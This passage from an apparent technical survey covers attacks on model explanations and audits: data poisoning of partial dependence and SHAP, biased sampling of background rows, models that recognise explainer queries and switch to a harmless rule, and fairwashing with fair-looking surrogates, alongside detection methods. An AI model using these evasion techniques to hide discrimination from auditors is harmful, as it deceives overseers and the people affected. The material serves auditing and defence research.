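Anders and colleagues propose a fix based on their theorem. The attacker can choose the gradient only in directions that leave the data surface, so the user projects the gradient onto the surface, which removes the part the attacker controls. In the lending example, projection changes the weights of both the honest and the altered model to 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, which makes the discrimination visible again.

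For real images, the user has to estimate the surface. For images of handwritten digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional patch through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for this, so they trained a separate network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and manipulated models looked alike. An attacker who trained directly against the projected maps still had some success, but much less.

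The projection removes the attacker's freedom only where the two models agree on the data surface. An image with a trigger may lie off that surface, and if the backdoor changes the label, the models disagree on the image even when it lies on the surface. Anders and colleagues tested manipulations that affect every input, so their results do not show whether projection would reveal a backdoor. They also describe the method as computationally demanding on datasets the size of ImageNet.

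The deletion test requires fewer resources, and a user can run it without a clean copy of the network. If altering the highlighted pixels lowers the label's score less than altering random pixels does, as happened with Heo and colleagues' manipulated network, the map does not show what drives the prediction. To detect a backdoor, the user would have to run the test on images that contain the trigger.

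## Changing global explanations by poisoning the data they are computed on

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole dataset, whereas a saliency map explains a single prediction. Many global explanations are averages over background data, so a model's owner who supplies that data for an audit can change the explanations without altering the model or its accuracy.

### How partial dependence works

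Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. According to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, US insurance regulators suggest these plots for checking pricing models. One example is the earlier curve of loan approvals by age, which came from setting everyone's age to the same value and averaging the model's decisions. For a model $f$, a feature $c$ and a dataset $X$ of $N$ rows, the height of the curve at the value $z$ is

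$$\text{PD}_c(z; X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i^{c=z}\big),$$

where $x_i^{c=z}$ is the $i$-th row with feature $c$ set to $z$.

Suppose the model is $f = x_1 x_2$. The curve for $x_1$ is then a straight line whose slope is the mean of $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 in four rows, the slope is +1. An attacker can change the slope to −1 by subtracting 2 from each of these values, without touching the model or the $x_1$ column. The plot then shows the output falling as $x_1$ rises.

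This attack can change the shape of the curve only if the model has an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In an additive model, $f = h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2)$, the curve for $x_1$ is $h_1$ plus the mean of $h_2$, so altering $x_2$ only moves the curve up or down. If $f = h_1(x_1)\,h_2(x_2)$, the curve is $h_1$ times the mean of $h_2$, so the attacker can stretch it, flatten it or turn it upside down by altering $x_2$.

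Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove a limit on how far the curve can move at any value of the feature:

$$\big|\text{PD}_c(z; p) - \text{PD}_c(z; p')\big| \le 2B\, d_{\text{TV}}(p, p').$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute output of the model, and $p$ and $p'$ are the distributions of the other features before and after the attack. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the smallest share of the probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the model outputs probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from each leaves the difference between the curves unchanged and reduces $B$ to 0.5. The curve can then move by at most $d_{\text{TV}}$, so an attacker who replaces 10% of the rows can shift it by at most 10 percentage points.

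One of their examples reaches this limit. The model outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the curve for $x_1$ is 0.25 at negative values and 0.75 at positive ones. Spreading $x_2$ evenly between −3 and 1 instead swaps the two levels. This shifts half of the probability and changes the curve by 0.5.

The bound is of little use when the attacker changes every row slightly. The original and altered datasets may then have no row in common, in which case the distance between them is at its maximum of 1 and the bound allows any change in the curve. How far the curve actually moves depends on how sharply the model responds to small changes in the other features.

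### Searching for a poisoned dataset

In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) optimize the whole background dataset except the column of the explained feature. The model is fixed, so the attacker doesn't need the inner level of the bilevel template, which simulates training.

They use two objectives. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a desired curve $T$ and minimizes the mean squared difference between it and the actual curve over a grid $Z$ of values:

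$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(X) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\big(\text{PD}_c(z; X) - T(z)\big)^2.$$

The other attack has no target and moves the curve as far as possible from the one computed on the original data $X'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{max}}(X) = -\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\big(\text{PD}_c(z; X) - \text{PD}_c(z; X')\big)^2.$$

On its own, the maximal-change attack mostly shifts the curve up or down, because that easily increases the distance between the two curves. Baniecki and colleagues therefore first centre both curves by subtracting each curve's average over the grid. A vertical shift then no longer increases the distance, so the attack has to change the curve's shape.

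If the attacker can differentiate the model's output with respect to its inputs, as with a neural network, gradient descent solves the problem. For feature $j$ in row $i$, the gradient of the targeted loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}}{\partial X_{ij}} = \frac{2}{|Z|\,N}\sum_{z \in Z}\big(\text{PD}_c(z; X) - T(z)\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x_i^{c=z}\big).$$

The attacker moves the feature to lower the output where the curve is too high and to raise it where the curve is too low.

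For other models, Baniecki and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's outputs. It starts with many copies of the original dataset, adds random noise to each, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pair up some of the datasets and make new ones by combining columns from each pair.
2. Add noise to every dataset, scaled to each column's standard deviation.
3. Compute the partial dependence curve and the loss for each dataset.
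4. Keep mostly the datasets with the lowest loss, always including the best few.

The attacker can hold chosen columns fixed and keep all values within their original range so that, for example, no row contains an impossible blood pressure. Rows can still contain implausible combinations of values.

### How far the curves moved

Baniecki and colleagues tested the attacks on two small datasets. The first is synthetic, with features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target

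$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

They attacked the curve for $x_1$, which interacts with $x_2$. The second dataset contains medical records for predicting heart disease, with five continuous and eight categorical features. In this dataset, they attacked the curve for age and left the categorical features alone.

The gradient version of the targeted attack could reverse the direction of a neural network's curve on both datasets. The table shows results for the maximal-change attack with the genetic algorithm, as means and standard deviations over six runs. Baniecki and colleagues multiply the mean squared change by 1,000 for the synthetic data and by a million for the heart data. The "typical change" columns give the square root of the mean squared change without this scaling.

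| Model | Synthetic data, reported change | Typical change | Heart data, reported change | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 ± 0 | 0 | 2 ± 3 | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 152 ± 76 | 0.39 | 20 ± 5 | 0.4 points |
| Gradient boosting | 127 ± 71 | 0.36 | 77 ± 28 | 0.9 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 164 ± 61 | 0.40 | 133 ± 21 | 1.2 points |
| Neural network | 269 ± 189 | 0.52 | 501 ± 52 | 2.2 points |
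| Decision tree | 332 ± 172 | 0.58 | 798 ± 192 | 2.8 points |
| Support vector machine | 576 ± 580 | 0.76 | 451 ± 25 | 2.1 points |

The linear model's curve barely moved, as expected from the argument about additive models. The other curves did change, but modestly. On the heart data, even the decision tree's curve typically moved by less than three percentage points. On the synthetic data, the true curve for $x_1$ spans about 7 units, roughly nine times the largest typical change in the table. The genetic algorithm is a random search, so a better search might find data that changes the curves more.

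Baniecki and colleagues conclude that complex models are easier to manipulate. Their results for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, clearly support this. As the number of trees rose from 10 to 320, the reported change in the explanation grew from 57 to 210 on the synthetic data and from 1 to 321 on the heart data. Random forests, which average their trees, did not follow this pattern over the same range. The change fell from 62 to 13 on the heart data and stayed between 201 and 233 on the synthetic data. Averaging many trees makes a forest's output smoother, so the number of trees is a poor measure of how sharply the forest responds to small changes.

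Deeper neural networks were more vulnerable. On the heart data, the gradient attack scored 134 against a network with three layers of 128 units, but 6 against a network with one such layer. Adding eight columns of noise before training raised the score against a network with three layers of 32 units from 41 to 227. A network can learn spurious interactions with irrelevant features, which gives the attacker more columns to exploit.

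The paper's illustrations show larger effects. In one, an auditor checks whether a support vector machine depends on a patient's sex. One poisoned dataset gives a value of about 0.5, which suggests that the model treats the sexes alike. Another gives about 0.7, which suggests that the model treats them differently, and an attacker could use this result to discredit a fair model.

### Whether an auditor would notice

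Baniecki and colleagues had to alter only two of the heart dataset's 13 features to make the age curve slope upwards or downwards. They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. Averaged over the features, the distance was 0.027 for the upward curve and 0.021 for the downward one. For the two datasets about sex, in which they altered three features, the averages were 0.023 and 0.026.

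These figures probably understate the changes. If the average covers all 13 features, the two altered ones moved by about 0.18 each in the upward case. The measure is also computed for each feature separately, so it cannot detect broken relationships between them. An altered dataset might have the usual spread of ages and heart rates but pair old patients with the heart rates of young ones.

Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor has no access to the original data. An auditor with an independent sample can recompute the curve from it. A probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 400 independent rows the standard error at each point of the curve is at most 0.025, and the auditor would know the curve's height to within about five percentage points. This would expose a shift of 20 percentage points, but not the shifts of two or three points in the table.

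The independent sample must also come from the right population. A lender's applicants may differ from the general public in income and age, and if the model contains interactions, data from the two groups will produce different curves without any tampering. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask how the owner chose the data, but it doesn't prove fraud.

### How SHAP depends on background data

SHAP is a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. To explain an input $x$, it starts from a baseline row $z$, replaces one feature at a time with its value in $x$, and records how much the output changes. It then averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders of replacement.

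For the same $f = x_1x_2$, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (1, 1), the output rises from 1 to 6. Changing $x_1$ first adds 1 and changing it second adds 3, so its share is the average, 2. The share of $x_2$ is 3, and the two shares add up to the rise of 5.

Now suppose the attacker changes the baseline to (1, −3), leaving the model, the input and the baseline's value of $x_1$ the same as before. If $x_1$ changes first, the output falls from −3 to −6, and if it changes second, the output rises from 3 to 6. These contributions cancel, so the share of $x_1$ is zero.

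In practice, SHAP averages over many baseline rows, called the background data. *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) introduced an attack that perturbs these rows, and evaluated it on healthcare and financial data. Like the attack on partial dependence, it works with any type of model.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) tested this genetic approach against an auditor who runs statistical tests. On two datasets with 20 and 98 features, the tests soon flagged the altered data. They flagged it less often on the Adult dataset of census records, but there the attack reduced the importance of gender by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. Laberge and colleagues blame the random changes, which ignore correlations between features and can produce unrealistic rows. The attack on partial dependence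 changes data in the same way, so similar tests might expose it too.

### Choosing a biased sample of real rows

Laberge and colleagues' own attack changes no values at all. A company gives the auditor genuine rows but chooses which ones.

In their scenario, the auditor receives the model's output for everyone in two groups, such as women and men, and finds that the averages differ. The company replies that the model doesn't use gender directly and that other, acceptable features explain the gap. To check this, the auditor wants to use SHAP, with women as the inputs and men as the background. For privacy reasons, the company provides only a sample of each group. The SHAP values, averaged over both samples, add up to the gap between the samples' average outputs, and a large value for gender would count against the company.

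The company draws the sample of women honestly and manipulates the sample of men. For each man $j$, it computes $\phi_j$, the value SHAP would give gender if he were the only background row. It then looks for sampling weights $\omega_j$ that minimize

$$\Big|\sum_j \omega_j \phi_j\Big| + \lambda\, W(\omega),$$

where $W(\omega)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs on the weighted sample and on all the men. This distance measures how far the outputs would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. (Laberge and colleagues fix the sign of the sum in advance instead of taking its absolute value, which makes the problem easier to solve.) The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the company puts on avoiding detection.

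The method works because people with the same score can have very different values of $\phi_j$. Suppose the model gives 100 men the same score, and $\phi_j$ for gender is −0.3 for 50 of them and zero for the other 50. The average $\phi_j$ is about −0.15 in a random sample and zero in a sample drawn only from the second group. Because all the scores are identical, no test that compares scores can distinguish the two samples.

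The auditor runs two tests on each group. One compares the distribution of outputs in the company's sample with that in a random sample, and the other compares the sample's average output with the group's known average. The tests wrongly flagged 3.8% to 5.0% of honestly drawn samples. The company can run the same tests in advance, and in one worked example it rejects any set of weights whose samples fail more than 10% of the time.

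The table shows the results for samples of 200 rows. Laberge and colleagues attacked random forests and gradient-boosted trees on all four datasets, and neural networks on the first two.

| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive feature | Median fall in the feature's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether an offender will reoffend | Race | About 90% |
| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Gender | About 50% |
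| Marketing | Whether a bank customer will subscribe to a deposit | Age | About 90% |
| Communities | Whether violent crime is below the median | Share of white residents | About 50% |

The tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. Finding the weights took between 30 seconds and three minutes. Drawing random samples for as long and keeping the best one was much less effective.

The attack shifts the attribution for the gap between the groups from gender to other features, since the SHAP values must still add up to roughly the same total. It doesn't hide the gap itself, which the auditor has already measured. The attack can fail if the auditor also regards those other features as sensitive. In preliminary tests on Adult, Laberge and colleagues tried to reduce the attributions of gender, relationship and marital status together. Two of the three fell considerably, but the third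 stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The attack also needs the model to have an interaction between gender and other features. In an additive model, changing gender from man to woman changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so every $\phi_j$ is equal and no choice of rows can change the average.

The simplest defence is for the auditor to choose the rows. In this scenario, the auditor has a list of outputs for everyone, so they could pick 200 entries at random and ask for their features. This reveals no more personal data than the company's own sample. The auditor can run the model on those rows and check that the outputs match the list. A company could still invent feature values that produce the listed outputs, but it would have to falsify records instead of just selecting them.

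### Changing how the data are encoded or matched

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that a feature's SHAP importance depends on how the developer encodes it. In the paper's attack, the developer searches for an encoding that lowers a protected feature in SHAP's ranking, for example by regrouping the race categories in US income data. The auditor can compute SHAP values for any person in the dataset but cannot change the encoding. Independent data would not help, because the auditor would have to encode it the same way.

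*The Unseen Hand* (2026) introduces shuffling attacks, which make many small random changes. One setting limits how far each shift can reach, and the number of repetitions determines the attack's overall strength. The paper reports that these attacks can change how fair a model appears and undermine SHAP explanations. It also argues that an attack with a low probability of change at each step can go undetected for a long time.

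### Changing the model where there are no data

Independent background data protect an auditor only if no one has tampered with the model. Xin and colleagues change the model but not the data, so the auditor can inspect every row without finding anything wrong.

Their attack exploits the unrealistic rows that partial dependence creates. To compute the curve for a driver's age, the analyst might set the age to 20 in a row that describes someone with 40 years of driving experience. No real customer looks like this, so the owner can freely choose the model's output for such rows.

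The owner trains a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, made by drawing each feature independently. The altered model gives its original output for any row that looks real and a substitute output for the rest. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the rows looks unrealistic once the age is set to $z$, the average output on the other rows is $\rho$, and the owner wants the curve to have height $T$. The substitute output must be

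$$\gamma = \frac{T - (1-\lambda)\rho}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$, the substitute value is 0.05. The plot shows 0.5, although the model's average output on realistic rows is 0.8. If only 10% of the rows look unrealistic, the substitute value would have to be −2.2, which is impossible for a probability and easy to notice. The attack therefore works best when the feature is closely related to others.

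Xin and colleagues tested the attack on the COMPAS data and on almost 100,000 French car insurance policies, where the driver's age has a correlation of 0.92 with another feature. They made the curves for two features nearly flat at the same time. The attack does not need strong correlations. In a simulation with six features and pairwise correlations of 0.3, they still changed two curves while keeping 92% of the original predictions. The other 8% of real rows got a substitute output because the classifier misclassified them as artificial. Unlike poisoning the background data, this attack can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat.

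### Individual curves and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence curve is the average of many individual curves, one for each row. Plotting all the individual curves can expose Xin and colleagues' attack, because the substitute outputs look out of place. An analyst with many rows might plot only the 10th and 90th percentiles, which reveals much less.

Individual curves offer less protection against poisoned data. In the example with $f = x_1x_2$, the slope of each row's line is its $x_2$. After the attacker subtracts 2 from every $x_2$, the slopes are −2, −1, −1 and 0, and none looks suspicious. The plot would help if the attacker changed only some rows, since a few steep lines would stand out.

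Accumulated local effects are a common alternative to partial dependence. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow intervals and, for the rows whose real value falls in each interval, measures how the model's output changes when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval and adds the averages up across intervals. This method never assigns an age of 20 to a driver with 40 years of experience, so Xin and colleagues' attack has few unrealistic rows to exploit.

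Accumulated local effects still depend on the background data. With $f = x_1x_2$, the output changes across an interval in proportion to $x_2$, so reversing the sign of the mean of $x_2$ in every interval reverses this curve as well. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accumulated local effects can change, which grows with how steep the model is and with how far the attacker has changed the other features among rows with similar values of the explained feature. A research summary published by NCN, a Polish research funder, reports preliminary work in which poisoned data changed partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP values on a financial task.

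## Fairwashing a discriminatory model before an audit

Fairwashing makes an unfair model look fair without changing how it treats people. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai et al., 2019) defines the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. When an outsider poisons training data, the attack harms the model's owner, who would want to find and remove the poison. In fairwashing, the owner is the attacker, and the model already does what the owner wants. The victims are the auditor and the people the model discriminates against.

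A model's owner can hide discrimination from an audit by choosing biased background data for SHAP. The owner can also leave the data alone and change the explanation or the model.

### A fair-looking substitute for the real model

Suppose a group of rejected loan applicants demands an explanation. The lender's real model $b$ is too complex to read, so the lender offers a surrogate, a simple model $c$ that imitates it, such as a short list of if-then rules. Aïvodji and colleagues judge a surrogate by two numbers. Fidelity is the share of people in a dataset $X$ for whom the two models give the same decision:

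$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}[c(x) = b(x)].$$

Unfairness is the difference between the approval rates of two groups, where $s$ marks the group:

$$\text{unfairness}(c) = \big|P(c(x)=1 \mid s=1) - P(c(x)=1 \mid s=0)\big|.$$

A surrogate can appear fair and still agree closely with the real model. Suppose the real model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The surrogate rejects 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the rejected women. It then approves 250 people in each group, so its gap is zero, and it agrees with the real model on 90% of applicants, even though the lender's actual decisions still reject 300 women.

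To find such surrogates, Aïvodji and colleagues wrote an algorithm called LaundryML, which searches for rule lists that minimize

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

The error is the share of people on whom the list disagrees with the real model, and $K$ is the number of rules. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on looking fair. After finding the best list, the algorithm forbids one of its conditions and searches again for alternatives. In the experiments, it produced 50 lists for each setting. From those with at most half the real model's unfairness, Aïvodji and colleagues picked the one with the highest fidelity.

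The real models were random forests trained on the Adult and COMPAS data. The last column shows where FairML, an auditing tool, ranked the sensitive feature by importance in the real model and in the surrogate.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Unfairness, real model → surrogate | Fidelity | Importance rank, real model → surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 0.13 → 0.058 | 90.8% | 2nd → last |
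| COMPAS | Race | 0.17 → 0.080 | 74.8% | 5th → 13th |

The COMPAS surrogate gives a different decision from the random forest for one person in four, which an auditor might not accept. Fairwashing explains few of these differences, because changing the decisions for 9% of the smaller group, or at most 4.5% of everyone, is enough to reduce a gap by 9 percentage points. Most of the differences must come from using a short rule list to imitate a random forest.

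Single decisions are easier to rationalize. Aïvodji and colleagues examined each rejected woman in the Adult data whose neighbourhood of similar people had a gap above 0.05. For every one of them, they found a rule list that gave the same decision and had no gap within that neighbourhood.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, used logistic regression as the surrogate. For several types of model, the surrogate was half as unfair as the original, with fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card data. The credit card result means little because the original models' unfairness gaps on that data were only 0.01 to 0.04. On the other datasets, the fairwashed surrogates were almost as faithful as surrogates built without a fairness constraint.

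### Recognizing the explainer's queries

The owner may have to let the auditor query the real model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that discriminates against real people but follows a harmless rule when an explanation method probes it.

LIME explains one prediction by making many noisy copies of the input and running the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. SHAP also runs the model on artificial inputs, which it makes by replacing some features with background values. Many of these inputs look unlike any real person. The owner can therefore deploy

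$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real},\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the discriminatory model and $\psi$ the harmless one. To tell the two kinds of input apart, the owner perturbs the training data in the way the explainer would and trains a classifier to separate the results from the originals. Xin and colleagues' attack on partial dependence works in the same way, and both exploit the freedom to choose a model's output away from real data.

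For example, a lender records an applicant's group and whether the application arrived on a weekend, each as 0 or 1. The discriminatory model rejects everyone whose group value is above 0.5, and the harmless rule approves everyone whose weekend value is above 0.5. LIME's noise gives its copies fractional values, which no real applicant has, so the lender can recognize every copy.

| Group | Weekend | Discriminatory model | Model with the disguise |
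|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Approve | Reject |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Reject | Approve |

If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the linear formula for the discriminatory model has a coefficient of −1.67 for group and zero for weekend. The formula for the disguised model has a coefficient of zero for group and +1.25 for weekend. Real applicants have whole-number values, so the lender still rejects everyone in group 1.

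### Results on COMPAS, German Credit and Communities and Crime

Slack and colleagues built the most discriminatory models possible, which base every decision on the sensitive feature alone. For COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, which describes about 2,000 US communities, the harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race. For German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, it used loan payments relative to income. A random forest detected the artificial inputs.

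The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation. The last column instead shows the share of real test cases in which the model disguised against SHAP still gave the same answer as the discriminatory model.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled, one harmless feature | SHAP fooled, two harmless features | Real cases unchanged, SHAP attack |
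|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

The models disguised to fool LIME gave the discriminatory answer on every real test case. In one COMPAS example, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, while its coefficient for the invented feature went from zero to 0.42.

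The attack worked less well against SHAP. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average background prediction, which tends to spread importance over several features when no single one explains the output. The disguise also changed more of the model's answers on real cases. In Communities and Crime, the detector misclassified enough real cases as artificial to change a quarter of the answers. An owner with an accurate model would probably lose accuracy this way, but these experiments cannot show how much, because the original models used only the sensitive feature.

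The attack's success depends on how accurate the detector is. On COMPAS, LIME continued to reveal race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, and then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at an F1 score of about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. The owner also has to know which explainer the auditor will use, since models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP.

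An auditor can detect the discrimination by running the model on real records and comparing the groups' outcomes. The original COMPAS model labels all African-American defendants, and only them, high-risk, and the version disguised against LIME labels real defendants the same way. The attack succeeds only if the auditor relies on the explanation instead of measuring the model's decisions.

### Training a model to hide a feature's importance

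Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, need no detector. They retrain a finished neural network with a penalty on its sensitivity to one chosen feature $j$:

$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|.$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss over $n$ training examples and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network learns to predict well while small changes in a feature such as gender barely affect its loss.

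Dimanov and colleagues tested six explanation methods, and gender lost importance under all of them. On the Adult dataset, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for an average of 3,821 people before retraining and 0.1 afterwards. For LIME, the number fell from 4,029 to 29. The effect carried over to people outside the training data, and the researchers report little change in accuracy.

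It is less clear that gender still drives the decisions here than in the attack on LIME and SHAP, where the original model uses only gender. Across four datasets, six measures of unfairness did not consistently rise or fall after retraining. The groups' outcomes therefore stayed about as unequal as before, but this does not prove that the network still uses the gender column. It may now rely on features closely related to gender, such as marital status. An explanation that gives the gender column little importance would then be accurate, but it would still be misleading about the discrimination.

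A network could also keep using gender while its gradient with respect to gender is zero at every real data point. Its output might be flat near 0 and near 1, the only values gender takes in the data, and jump somewhere between them. A gradient map would miss the jump, but LIME and SHAP also test values away from the original and should detect it. Since gender's importance fell under those methods too, a shift to related features seems more likely. A direct test is to switch each person's recorded gender, keep everything else fixed and count how many decisions change. This would reveal use of the gender column but not of substitutes for it.

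Dimanov and colleagues also show that a model can ignore age and still treat age groups very differently. In their example, a model that uses only another feature approves both mature applicants who deserve approval and rejects the only young applicant who does. A low importance score is therefore poor evidence of fairness, even when nobody has manipulated the score.

### Can an auditor detect a dishonest surrogate?

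In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues found that fairwashed surrogates had similar fidelity and unfairness on the people they were built for and on people the owner had not seen. The surrogates also carried over to other models. One built for a neural network agreed with it on 95% of cases in the Adult dataset, and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. A low fidelity score could expose some attacks, but most would pass a fidelity check.

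Comparing fidelity between men and women may not help either. In the earlier lending example, with 500 men and 500 women, the surrogate rejects 50 men whom the real model approves and approves 50 women whom the real model rejects. Its fidelity is 90% in both groups, even though the errors go in opposite directions.

In 2022, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues used this difference to build a detector in *Washing The Unwashable*. They assume that there are two possible decisions and two groups, and that the owner supplies a surrogate for the whole model. The auditor can query the surrogate and has the complaining users' data and the decisions they actually received, but doesn't need access to the real model.

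For group $a$, let $p_a$ be the real model's approval rate. Let $T_a$ be the share of its approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $F_a$ the share of its rejections that the surrogate approves. The surrogate's approval rate is then

$$P(c(x)=1 \mid a) = T_a\,p_a + F_a\,(1-p_a).$$

If $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$\text{gap}(c) = (T-F)\,\text{gap}(b).$$

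A surrogate trained without intent to deceive, with $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, therefore shows a gap of 16 points when the real gap is 20. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate while the real model is unfair. The formula supports a narrower claim, that an imperfect surrogate understates the gap if it makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Unequal errors can shrink, preserve or enlarge the gap. Even so, a surrogate that looks fairer than the real model does not prove deliberate deception by its owner.

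FRAUD-Detect compares $T$ and $F$ between the groups and raises an alarm if they differ too much. In the lending example, $T$ is 83% for men and 100% for women, while $F$ is zero for men and 17% for women. The detector measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In one COMPAS test, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence.

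The detector limits how much an owner who knows about it can hide, but does not prevent fairwashing. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, an alarm threshold of 0.2 let the owner present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the owner could present without detection was 0.107, half the real gap. A lower threshold would let the owner hide less, but could lead to false accusations against honest owners, whose surrogates also make unequal errors.

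Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, object that the owner knows the reference the detector compares the surrogate with, because it comes from the owner's own model. The owner can therefore look for a fair surrogate that is close enough to it to pass. The result at a threshold of 0.2 supports their objection.

If the recorded decisions about the complainants are genuine, the auditor can also compute the gap in those decisions without a surrogate. Complainants may not be typical of all customers, but this check shows whether the surrogate's explanation fits their cases.

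### Audits that use the auditor's own data

A company can also give the auditor different decisions from those it gives its users. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that auditors usually have to announce an audit in advance. They cite two projects in which outside researchers found inconsistencies in Meta's data or in its algorithm's behaviour, although an inconsistency does not prove intent to deceive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that, in its model of an audit, fairwashing cannot be detected without an external reference. It proposes checking whether the company's answers are consistent with a second, trusted source of information.

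Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use labelled data that the auditor has collected independently. The auditor sends the company a set of cases, measures the gap between groups in its answers and counts how many answers disagree with the labels. A company that wants to appear fair has to change some answers, and the auditor detects this when there are too many disagreements.

Suppose the real model is wrong on 150 of 1,000 cases, and closing its gap between the groups requires changing 100 answers. If all 100 were correct, changing them raises the total to 250 errors, and an auditor who allows 200 errors will notice. If all 100 were wrong, the total falls to 50, and the manipulated answers look more accurate than the honest ones. The check therefore works best when the labels differ between the groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that it cannot detect the manipulation if the labels show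 no gap.

The auditor must also keep the reference data private. If the company knows which sets of answers the auditor would consider plausible, it can choose one that is also fair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this strategy always passes the audit when such a set exists, so a public benchmark is a poor reference.

They tested the method on US employment records and on photographs of celebrities, with up to 5,000 audit cases. Before they applied an alarm threshold, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognize smiling faces, the gap a company could hide undetected fell to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three tests, a company could still hide some of the gap however many cases the auditor used. Smiling is easy to recognize, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. Decisions about credit or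 crime are much harder to predict, so the limit would have to be looser.

This audit can catch a company that falsifies its answers, but not one that answers honestly and then changes its model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies such a switch, from a fair model to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. Even though its auditor knows what type of model the company uses, the paper leaves open whether a practical audit can resist manipulation.

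### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

The owner can also commit to one model and prove facts about it in zero knowledge, as in Confidential Guardian. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the fairness of confidential neural networks. A valid proof would rule out a false claim about the committed model, but it would expose a later switch to another model only if users could also check that their own decisions came from the committed one.

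In OATH, the system described in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the owner commits to a model and a dataset, then proves a limit on the gap between groups on that dataset. If the owner has chosen unrepresentative people for the dataset, the gap may exceed that limit in actual use, even though the proof is correct.

A small change in the data can be enough to make a discriminatory model look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) measures how much a dataset must change before one group's approval rate is at least 80% of the other's. On the Adult dataset, eight methods achieved this with a divergence of only 0.02 to 0.03 in the combined distribution of gender and decisions, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. An auditor with a few hundred independent records could probably notice this change, but one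 who sees only the owner's dataset has nothing to compare it with.

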